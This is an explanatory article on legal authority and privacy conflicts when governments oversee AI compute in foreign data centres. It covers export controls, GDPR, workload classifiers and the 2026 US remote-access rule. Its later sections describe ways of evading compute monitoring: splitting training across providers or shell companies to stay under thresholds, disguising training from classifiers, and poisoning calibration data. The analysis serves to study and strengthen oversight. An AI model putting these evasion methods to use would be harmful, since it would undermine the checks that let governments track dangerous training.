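# Privacy and jurisdictional conflicts in overseeing AI computing in foreign data centres

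## Who has authority over a data centre abroad

Overseeing AI computing in foreign data centres means finding out who uses large clusters of AI chips in another country, and for what. The United States does most of this, since American firms design most of the chips and own much of the equipment. The records that would show this use belong to companies that must also obey the country where the data centre is. That country's privacy, secrecy or security laws may forbid disclosure, or its government may dislike foreign officials supervising a business on its soil.

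*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. People measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or arithmetic operations. *Compute oversight* means government rules that require records, checks or limits on who uses large amounts of compute and for what.

### Why governments watch compute

A government that wants to supervise AI could in principle watch the researchers, the algorithms or the training data, but all of these are easier to move than chips in bulk, and algorithms and data can be copied almost for free. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest AI data centre by power draws 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, and compares a site of this size to a mid-sized city such as San Diego. Amazon owns the site, which is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and serves the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch works from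 satellite images and building permits, and sometimes finds sites by luck. Its *Methodology* describes how a search for one Meta site turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

Chips are also countable. Epoch converts each chip model into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. World capacity has reached 17.1 million of these units and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Few firms make these chips. Nvidia's account for over 60% of that capacity, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it.

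This is still far from a complete count. Epoch AI's map of sites covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies, queries cloud companies' public interfaces to learn which chip models each location offers, but the companies do not disclose how many chips they have there. Smuggling makes the count even less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 analysis that found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips entering China illegally through Malaysia.

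A satellite image cannot show who is renting the machines. A government needs to learn that from the *compute provider*, the firm that rents computing power to customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers act as intermediaries, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. Providers would keep records, verify what customers do, cut off rule-breakers where necessary, and secure their own systems. They already hold billing data and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can probably use these data to tell whether a job is training a model or answering users' requests, and how much compute it has consumed, without reading the customer's code. Checking details such as what data went into a model does require access to code and data. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work can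 move to places with laxer rules unless many countries adopt such a scheme, and that international cooperation has to deal with the privacy problems of having data centres around the world.

### The parties in one data centre

People speak of "a Malaysian data centre" or "an American cloud" as though one flag covered everything inside. At least six parties can be involved:

- the landowner, who owns the site and perhaps the building;
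- the operator, who runs the facility, including its power, cooling and physical security;
- the chip owner;
- the compute provider, who may or may not own the chips;
- the customer, who rents the computing power;
- the customer's users, who send requests to a model and usually have no idea where it runs.

One company often fills several of these roles, but the chain can be long even within one country. In its 2025 data, Epoch AI recorded an expected arrangement for part of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in which Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All three companies are American, so the chain raises no major jurisdictional question.

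The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported in March 2026 on Aolani Cloud, a provider with a holding company in the Cayman Islands and a Singaporean venture firm among its founding investors. Since February 2025 Aolani has leased servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Authority over these servers is complicated because they are in Malaysia, the provider's holding company is in the Cayman Islands, the chips are American-designed and the customer is Chinese. A planned expansion would add roughly 36,000 newer chips at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*; Aolani was operating about $100 million of hardware at the time. Aolani stressed that its customers do not own the chips. This also matters legally, because a rule about exporting chips to China does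 not necessarily cover a Chinese firm that only uses them over a network.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell who owns the chips in a data centre. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), an entry on a site in Johor, Malaysia, estimates the site's computing capacity at 584,000 H100-equivalents and its capital cost at $17.9 billion, but lists the chip owner as unknown.

### Grounds for claiming authority

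International law recognises several links that let a state claim *jurisdiction*, meaning legal authority, over a person or an act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applied these links to data centres, starting from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American summary of the rules.

Governments invoke territory more often than any other link to a data centre. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, so nobody seriously contests the claim of the *host state*, where the data centre stands. This claim is also the most useful in practice. *The geography of AI compute*, by OECD researchers, notes that physical jurisdiction lets a government enforce standards and manage access.

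The Restatement extends the territorial principle to conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. A cyberattack launched from a cluster in Johor against hospitals in Ohio would plainly qualify. The principle is much harder to apply to a training run that might one day produce a dangerous model, and such runs are a large part of what overseers worry about.

A state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so the United States can claim authority over an American provider's data centres in Frankfurt or Johor. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored (Richardson et al.). These laws also rely on the *protective principle*, which lets a state regulate foreign acts that threaten its security. Claims based on nationality are complicated by the fact that companies often work abroad through a local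 subsidiary, which is legally a local company. The home state then has to argue that the parent controls the subsidiary's records.

A state may also claim authority based on the origin of the goods. US export rules continue to apply to certain American chips, and to some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, after foreign buyers acquire them. This ground is less firmly established among the traditional grounds for jurisdiction, and other governments have long disputed it. Its reach is still very wide. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every foreign AI project for which they had information on the chips.

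Under these principles, two or three states can each have a reasonable claim to authority over the same server, and no general rule determines which claim takes priority.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

Claiming authority over conduct abroad is different from acting on that claim abroad. The classic source for this distinction is the *Lotus* case, which arose from a collision on the high seas in 1926 between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish vessel, the *Boz-Kourt*. Eight people on the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested and prosecuted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. France took the matter to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, and asked for 6,000 Turkish pounds in compensation. Turkey asked only for a ruling that its courts had jurisdiction.

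In deciding for Turkey in *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927), the judges laid down two propositions that lawyers still cite. First, unless some rule permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state". Second, this does not by itself bar a state from judging, within its own territory, what people did elsewhere. On this view, a state has wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad but almost none to enforce them there.

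The court split six to six and the President's casting vote decided the case, although one dissenter, Judge Moore, said he objected only because of the case's link with one article of the Turkish penal code. The ban on enforcement abroad still stands, but many lawyers now reject the permissive half of the judgment as too generous. They expect a state to show a genuine connection of the sort described above before it regulates conduct abroad.

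The United States may fine an American company at home for what its staff did in a Frankfurt data centre, but it may not send inspectors there to open the server racks unless Germany agrees. An overseeing state's power therefore depends on what it can reach at home: offices, bank accounts, executives and future chip supplies. It has little power over a provider with none of these. David Linthicum of the consultancy Deloitte predicted in Communications of the ACM's *Borders in the Cloud* (2018) that small cloud firms with no presence in a country would ignore its requests.

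Remote access makes it hard to distinguish domestic enforcement from enforcement abroad. Suppose an American official orders a company's staff in Virginia to copy a file from a German server. The US government would see this as domestic enforcement against a company in the United States. A German official may well see it as an exercise of American power on German territory, since the official is using the company's network to obtain what an American inspector may not collect there in person. The US Congress took the first view for criminal investigations in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which obliges American providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" even when it is stored abroad. *Sovereign Compute*, by ciphertalk, recounts that Microsoft France told a French Senate hearing under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee to keep data stored in France out of reach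 of the US authorities.

### Personal and non-personal data

How much of an obstacle the host country's law poses depends partly on what the records contain. *Personal data* is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, an identity number or location data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with it, including sending it abroad. Everything else is *non-personal data*, such as the number of chips a company rented or the hours they ran. Data protection law does not cover it, although contracts and trade-secret rules may still restrict its use. Real records mix the two kinds. For example, a customer file may hold a company's registration number next to a copy of its director's passport, and an access log that looks technical may show which engineer signed in and when.

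### Where the compute stands and who owns it

How often these conflicts arise depends on how much compute in one country is controlled by companies from another. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) proposed looking at three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. These levels happen to match three of the legal grounds: territory, nationality and origin of goods.

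Their census of nine large cloud companies found 132 "cloud regions" (clusters of linked data centres) with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The table shows that count alongside estimates that take size into account.

| What is measured | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
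| Location of AI cloud regions (ITPro) | 2025 | EU 27, United States 26, China 22, elsewhere 57 |
| Location of GPU cluster performance (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | United States about 75%, China 15% |
| Ownership of AI compute (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together 71% |
| Operators of data centre projects outside the US, by investment value (Richardson and colleagues) | To autumn 2024 | US firms 48%, domestic firms 11%, Chinese firms 5%, no operator identified 36% |

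The EU appears to match the United States in number of regions, but the two are very different in performance, because the count treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. Of the five largest AI data centres by power on Epoch's list in late November 2026, four are American and the fifth is the Johor site.

The company that owns a chip may not be the one using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent the great majority of the chips they use. Anyone who wants to know what the chips are doing therefore has to ask about the company renting them as well as the owner.

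Richardson and colleagues estimated potential US legal reach by combining the location of data centres with the nationality of their operators. They took an industry estimate that 54% of world capacity is in the United States and added the 48% of the remainder that American firms operate, which gives 76% (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48), or up to 80% for AI facilities. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge. The 48% is based on reported investment, includes planned projects, and leaves more than a third of the value with no known operator, which probably lowers the figure. Thin reporting on Chinese sites raises it. Epoch's location data suggests a ceiling of around 85% on US reach, because American firms operate little of the 15% of capacity in China. Reach here means only that Washington has a legal argument for obtaining records, and whether it gets them depends on the company's cooperation and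 on the host country.

### A cluster in Frankfurt

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an American provider owns a cluster in Frankfurt, in a building leased from a German landlord. A Berlin start-up has rented several thousand of the cluster's chips for two months. Officials in Washington suspect that a foreign company they have blacklisted is behind the start-up. They order the provider's headquarters to hand over the customer's file, which records who owns the start-up, who signed the contract, how much compute it used, and who logged in and from where.

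The United States can base its claim to authority on the provider's nationality and the origin of the chips, while Germany can base its claim on the data centre's location. The chip-hours are non-personal data, but the names, passport copies and login records fall under the GDPR, and a foreign order does not by itself make it lawful to send them abroad. If the provider sends the whole file, European regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. If it refuses, American officials can penalise it in the United States. Neither government would need to send officers across a border to impose these penalties, so the rule from the *Lotus* case does not protect the provider.

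## What records an overseer would ask for

In the Frankfurt case, officials in Washington demanded a whole customer file because of one suspicion, that a blacklisted company was behind the Berlin start-up. Ownership records would mostly settle that question, and login records would matter only if the ownership papers looked false. If the officials had instead wanted to know whether the start-up was training a very large model, they could have asked how many chips it used and for how long, without requesting any names. Overseers who request only the records their question requires avoid legal conflicts with the host country over the rest.

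### The records, from least to most intrusive

A *workload* is a computing job run on a cluster, such as training a model or answering users' requests (*inference*). *Workload metadata* are facts about the job that do not reveal its content, such as how many chips it used and for how long. *Workload content* is the code, the training data, users' prompts, the model's outputs, and its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

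| Record | Who holds it | Question it helps to answer | Does the provider already collect it? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer name and contact person | Compute provider | Who is renting the chips? | Yes, for billing | Staff names, identity documents, where people log in from |
| Ownership and headquarters | Customer; provider, if it has checked | Who controls the customer, and from which country? | Partly | Private investors, or a government's undisclosed stake |
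| Chips and chip-hours | Provider | How large could the job have been? | Yes, for billing | Scale and timing of a company's or a ministry's AI work |
| Power and network measurements | Provider for the servers, operator for the building | Is this training? Are several clusters working together? | Mostly, for maintenance | Work patterns; in fine detail, a model's design |
| Software environment | Provider on servers it manages, otherwise the customer | Is this AI work at all? Is the monitoring software intact? | Partly, for security | Engineering methods, unpatched weaknesses |
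| Code, training data, weights, prompts | Customer | What can the model do, and what did it learn from? | No | Trade secrets, users' private messages, classified material |
| Physical inspection | Operator and landowner control entry | Are the declared chips there? | No | Other tenants' equipment, security layout, government systems |

The table ranks the records by how much they reveal about the customer's business. Ranking them by legal difficulty would give a different order, because the first row contains personal data and the chip-hours in the third row usually do not.

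No single company holds all the records. Under the arrangement that Epoch AI expected at Abilene, OpenAI would have done the computing but Oracle's invoices would have named Microsoft as the customer, so an overseer who asked only Oracle would have misidentified the user.

### What providers already keep

Heim and colleagues proposed drawing these records from cloud companies, and the roles they gave providers require quite different amounts of work. A record keeper only has to store data its systems already produce. A verifier has to process that data, for instance to check a customer's statement that it is training several small models and not one large one. An enforcer restricts or cuts off access, sometimes based on information from the police rather than its own checks.

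Reporting to a government is a separate duty in this scheme. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep their measurements to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Most records from a foreign data centre, such as one in Frankfurt, would then never have to leave it.

Heim and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies to find out what data they store. Providers routinely store names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and device identifiers, many of which customers can fake. Records of what hardware a customer rented and for how many hours are the hardest to falsify, because the provider measures both itself, and they are also among the least personal.

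Ownership takes more effort to establish, because the name on an invoice often doesn't show who controls a customer through a chain of holding companies. Providers use *know-your-customer checks* (KYC) to establish who a customer is and who owns it. For risky clients, banks use "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately controls the client. Heim and colleagues think compute providers could do the same, because so few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model.

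The scheme is weakest where the AI developer owns the data centre, because no independent provider can check the developer's account and the developer has every reason to under-report. For these cases, Heim and colleagues fall back on whistleblower schemes and direct inspection by the regulator. Direct inspection is the most intrusive item in the table and the one a host country is most likely to refuse.

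### Measuring the size of a job

*Compute accounting* means estimating how many arithmetic operations a job consumed. The simplest version multiplies the number of chips, the time, the peak speed of each chip and the *utilisation*, which is the share of that peak the job achieves in practice. Suppose the Berlin start-up rented 4,000 H100 chips for 60 days, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second each and a utilisation of 40%:

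4,000 chips × 5,184,000 seconds × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The start-up's job comes to 82% of that threshold. An official can work this out from an invoice and one assumption about utilisation, without reading the customer's code.

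The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation, though. At full utilisation the same rental would yield about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold, and the job crosses the threshold at a utilisation of 49%. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish a theoretical estimate, based on what the customer rented, from an empirical one, based on counters in the chips. The theoretical estimate is sometimes enough. A customer with 400 chips for the same 60 days could not have passed 10²⁵ operations even at full utilisation, so an overseer can rule that customer out without measuring it. With 4,000 chips, the overseer also needs the measured utilisation.

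The format of the numbers also matters, because chips process shorter numbers faster. An A100, the H100's predecessor, can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. The EU's presumption counts all of a model's training, including any done on somebody else's chips.

Electricity use is a poor substitute for the provider's count. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared work an operator could hide from an inspector who trusts only a power meter. The energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In the worst case on A100 chips, the inspector could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster number format.)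 That bound fell to 0.059 when the inspector could make several other checks, such as re-running the declared work, but these require far more access than a request for chip-hours.

### Telling training from other work

Power and network measurements can show whether 4,000 chips are training a model, answering users' questions or simulating the weather, which chip-hours alone cannot. This is possible because training has a distinctive physical pattern. In inference, data pass forward through the model once. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update of the weights. On a large cluster, the chips also pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls regularly.

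Heim and colleagues cited earlier classifiers that identified types of AI job with about 95% accuracy. They were wary of this figure because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) later improved on this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they sampled nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 3.06%.

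These rates would still produce many false positives if training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of them are training, and the rates apply to each job. The classifier would catch about 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 303 others, so about three in four flags would be mistaken. If each flag sent a customer's file to a foreign government, most of those files would concern customers flagged by mistake. It makes sense to filter by chip-hours first and classify only the few very large jobs that remain. Heim and colleagues recommend roughly this procedure. They also recommend asking customers to declare what they are running, and following up by hand where the classifier is unsure.

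Customers may also disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari tried over five rounds to fool their own classifier, for example by mixing small amounts of training into a stream of inference. When the evader knew how the classifier worked and used a trick it had not been trained on, detection fell to between 43% and 87%. But the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several chips, and any job of interest to an overseer uses thousands. However, the largest machine they tested had only eight chips.

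All of this depends on readings that haven't been falsified. A customer who rents chips has little control over what the provider measures, but a company that runs its own hardware can feed false numbers to the monitoring software. An overseer who distrusts the company can put a sensor outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and sorted its work into training, inference and non-AI jobs with 97% accuracy. The methods they tried for disguising the work reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%.

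*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which an inspector records a chip's supply current while it does the declared work, then flags any later readings that look different. On one H200, this caught at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 4,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms a day. The method also requires an initial recording free of undeclared work. When Kimpson slipped 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of calibration data, the method raised no alarms for one kind of hidden training.

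It would be hard to persuade any host government to allow probes on thousands of individual chips. A single meter for the whole building might be easier. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for training's once-a-second rhythm in a facility's total power draw. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute observation. Their data came from a simulation, because measurements from real facilities are proprietary. They also list honest activities that could cause false alarms, such as testing a model in bulk, and note that batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the rhythm. Some data centres may install such batteries anyway to protect the grid.

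The evidence for classification is good on single chips and small servers, but nobody has yet published a test on a cluster as large as those that worry governments. The task may also get harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may come to look more alike as methods change, and that models can gain ability from extra computation during inference, which monitoring only training would miss.

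The word "metadata" can make these measurements sound more harmless than they are. Rahman and Tajdari describe their once-a-second readings as privacy-preserving, which seems fair. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the design and even the weights of AI models from physical emissions, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a model routes words between its internal parts. Heim and colleagues also warn that some metadata could expose details of a customer's data. An overseer's sampling rate therefore matters as much as the type of measurement. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded at 10 million samples a second, and their classifier worked almost as well with only one sample in 256.

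### A job spread over three countries

Now suppose the start-up rents 4,000 H100s from each of three providers, in Frankfurt, Johor and São Paulo, for the same 60 days. Each provider calculates that its job used 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Together the three clusters have performed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the threshold.

Such an arrangement can work if each site trains on its own chips and exchanges updates with the others over ordinary long-distance networks, as *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a trial with a small language model on three supercomputers. Communication added only 6% overhead, but the model had a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for one trained at a single site (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Splitting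 a job this way lowers the model's quality, at least for now, and none of these trials used close to 12,000 chips.

Splitting a job to stay under a reporting threshold is called *compute structuring*, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. The start-up could also split the job in sequence, training for 60 days in Frankfurt, then sending the half-trained weights to Johor and continuing there. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total. At 40% utilisation, the Frankfurt cluster alone would reach 10²⁵ operations on day 74, so a regulator could reasonably ask what happened to the model when the rental stopped on day 60.

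Adding up the chip-hours gives only an upper limit on the computing used for any one model, since the three clusters might be training three unrelated models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that network records might expose a split job by showing how much data a cluster sends and to which IP addresses, although the customer could probably mask the pattern. A burst of traffic leaving Frankfurt is weak evidence unless a burst of the same size reached Johor at the same moment, and checking that requires both providers' logs.

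Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that providers report the customer's identity, operation count and traffic volumes for every large job, either to each other or to a central body. They are optimistic because they expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host the most advanced training, and because the scheme would only need to slow evaders enough that a secret training run takes three years or more, by which time the rest of the field would have moved on. They see the main obstacle as political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

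Heim and colleagues argued that splitting a training run among providers would be impractical. A new generation of models takes about ten times the computation of the last, so a developer trying to keep every part below a threshold set just above today's models would need more than ten large providers. This argument holds for a threshold near the frontier, but not for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which three mid-sized rentals can together exceed.

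To protect customers, Seferis and Fist would let providers report a code in place of a legal name. The central body could then add up the start-up's computing use correctly only if all three providers used the same code for it, which would require someone to trace its ownership first. If the start-up signed its contracts in Johor and São Paulo through shell companies, the central body would receive three codes for three apparently unrelated customers, each below the threshold.

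## How US rules reach data centres abroad

Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have made AI chip sellers and data centre operators responsible for much of the work of finding out who owns those shell companies. This includes foreign businesses with no office in the United States.

US law reaches data centres abroad through export controls, which apply to chips whoever owns them, and disclosure orders, which apply to a company wherever it stores its records. US authority over the chips and the records at the same site can differ a lot. For example, the United States has strong authority over the American-designed chips in Aolani's servers in Malaysia but weak authority over the customer files, because the holding company is in the Cayman Islands.

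### Why renting out a chip was not exporting it

The Export Administration Regulations are the US rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The regulations apply to American-made items anywhere in the world, and the *foreign direct product rule* extends them to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. The rule covers the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if they go straight from there to Johor, Malaysia.

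A company may need a licence to export such an item from the United States, to *reexport* it from one foreign country to another, or to *transfer* it within a foreign country. A transfer means a change in who uses the item or what they use it for, so a company can need a new licence for a chip that hasn't moved.

For years, renting out a chip over a network counted as none of these. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside the regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The customer received no hardware or code. A Chinese company that could not buy a thousand advanced chips could therefore rent that many in Malaysia. Chinese firms could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, according to reports cited in *Remote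 Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The brief calculates that rentals on this scale would raise China's access to advanced compute by about 60%.

BIS narrowed the gap a little in May 2025. It warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that a data centre would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies, and knew that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not affect ordinary commercial training.

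### Earlier attempts to cover rented chips

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was close to the scheme Heim and colleagues had in mind. The reporting duty rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had issued no final rule by then, and the proposal appears to have gone no further.

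The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of countries. It also added a control on the weights of some advanced models. The American chipmakers' trade association (SIA, 2025) objected that officials had written the rule without formally consulting the industry, and rejected the government's assurance that most AI technology would be unaffected. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

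The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how BIS reviews licence applications to sell certain advanced chips directly to China. BIS used to presume it would refuse them, and now considers them case by case. Applicants must list remote users from certain countries of concern. The requirement applies only to companies seeking one of these licences, but it is a simple way for a government to obtain records from abroad. The government does not have to serve an order on a foreign company, because the company supplies the list to get the chips.

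### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an *interim final rule*, which means that it took effect before the public had a chance to comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. It adds a new section, 744.24, to the export regulations. A company needs a licence under this section if all of the following are true:

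- the item is an advanced AI chip, a server containing one, or certain related software and technology;
- the company is exporting, reexporting or transferring the item;
- the company knows that the item is for a data centre, in any country, that gives certain customers access to a significant amount of computing power;
- those customers have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (a group that includes China), or their *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, has its headquarters there.

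In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. A chip seller therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who rents the machines that use its chips.

Building the chip into a foreign product does not avoid the US rules either. BIS normally exempts foreign goods with only a small share of American content, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's client analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that this exemption does not apply here.

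The rule does not ban these rentals outright. BIS will consider each licence application on its merits.

### How many chips count as significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP), which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

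989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP for each chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3 chips

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold with its 759th H100. With Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, it takes 334 chips. The Berlin start-up's 4,000 H100s come to 63.3 million TPP, more than five times the threshold, so the provider in Frankfurt would need to know whether the start-up's ultimate parent is in China. At a site as large as DayOne's in Johor, the operator could cross the threshold by renting out about 0.13% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for it.

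TPP measures how fast the chips can work, while the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations measures how much work goes into a model. Running 759 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 16% of the EU figure. Reaching the EU threshold at that rate would take about 385 days. So the American rule covers customers who are far from training a model of the size that concerns European regulators. BIS justifies the rule by saying that computing power at this level can be used to train *or run* advanced models. Running them is probably the better argument for such a low number, because 759 H100s make a small training cluster by 2026 standards but can answer a great many requests.

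A capacity threshold is also easy on privacy, because the number of chips is in the rental contract.

Deciding which chips to add together is difficult. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", meaning facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Suppose a provider rents 300 H100s to a Chinese company at each of three linked sites. Each site supplies 4.7 million TPP, but together they supply 14.2 million, so the rental needs a licence. It is less clear whether a licence is needed if the customer rents from three unrelated providers and connects the clusters itself, as the Berlin start-up did in Frankfurt, Johor and São Paulo.

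It also matters whether BIS counts each customer separately. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to significant computing power for "an entity" and in another to significant volumes for "companies". If BIS counts all the relevant companies together, ten unrelated Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold. Morrison Foerster advise companies to raise the counting method in their comments and to consider keeping the chips that serve these customers separate from the rest.

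### New customers, old customers and exempt customers

A data centre may buy its chips for European customers and take on a Chinese one two years later. BIS requires a separate licence for the new use. Whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, has to apply, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A provider therefore has to keep checking its customers after the chips arrive.

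Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they face "future export restrictions". These would affect later chip shipments, so an operator that plans to expand has a much stronger reason to comply than one that already has all the chips it needs.

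Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments open to challenge. Any claim that those rentals were unlawful would be disputed, since BIS had twice advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power.

The licence requirement does not cover "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption is awkward for the provider to apply because, unlike the rest of the rule, it depends on what the customer is doing rather than who the customer is. ByteDance, for example, could use the same chips to rank videos or to train a chatbot. The classifiers that Rahman and Tajdari tested distinguish training from other work, but companies train recommender systems too, so finding that a job is training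 would not show whether it is exempt. The provider will probably have to rely on a statement from the customer or inspect the workload more closely than it would like.

### Five countries that now need licences

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries carry an unusually high risk of diversion, meaning chips may end up with someone other than the declared buyer. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

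Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement, provided that the seller reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore send H100s to its own site in Johor without this licence. It would need the other licence if it planned to rent more than 758 of them to a Chinese company.

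Aolani has no such exemption as long as its ultimate parent is outside the United States. Its planned expansion of roughly 36,000 chips would require a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. The expansion would probably also require one because of ByteDance, since the chips would total 47 times the threshold even if each were rated no higher than an H100.

BIS also says that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. The possible responses it lists are import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export system. This threat gives host governments a reason to supervise their data centres more closely, even where they do not object to Chinese customers.

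### What an operator has to find out

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. In practice, an operator needs to find out where each large customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, who else owns or controls the customer, how many chips it can use across linked sites, and whether any exemption applies.

Whether a rental needs a licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters, but BIS says that due diligence includes "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. Suppose a Chinese fund owns 20% of the Berlin start-up, and its German founders own the rest and run it from Berlin. On these facts the rental needs no licence, because the start-up has its headquarters in Germany and has no Chinese parent. The provider still has to find out about the fund, which will mean collecting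 shareholder records, probably with the names of individual investors.

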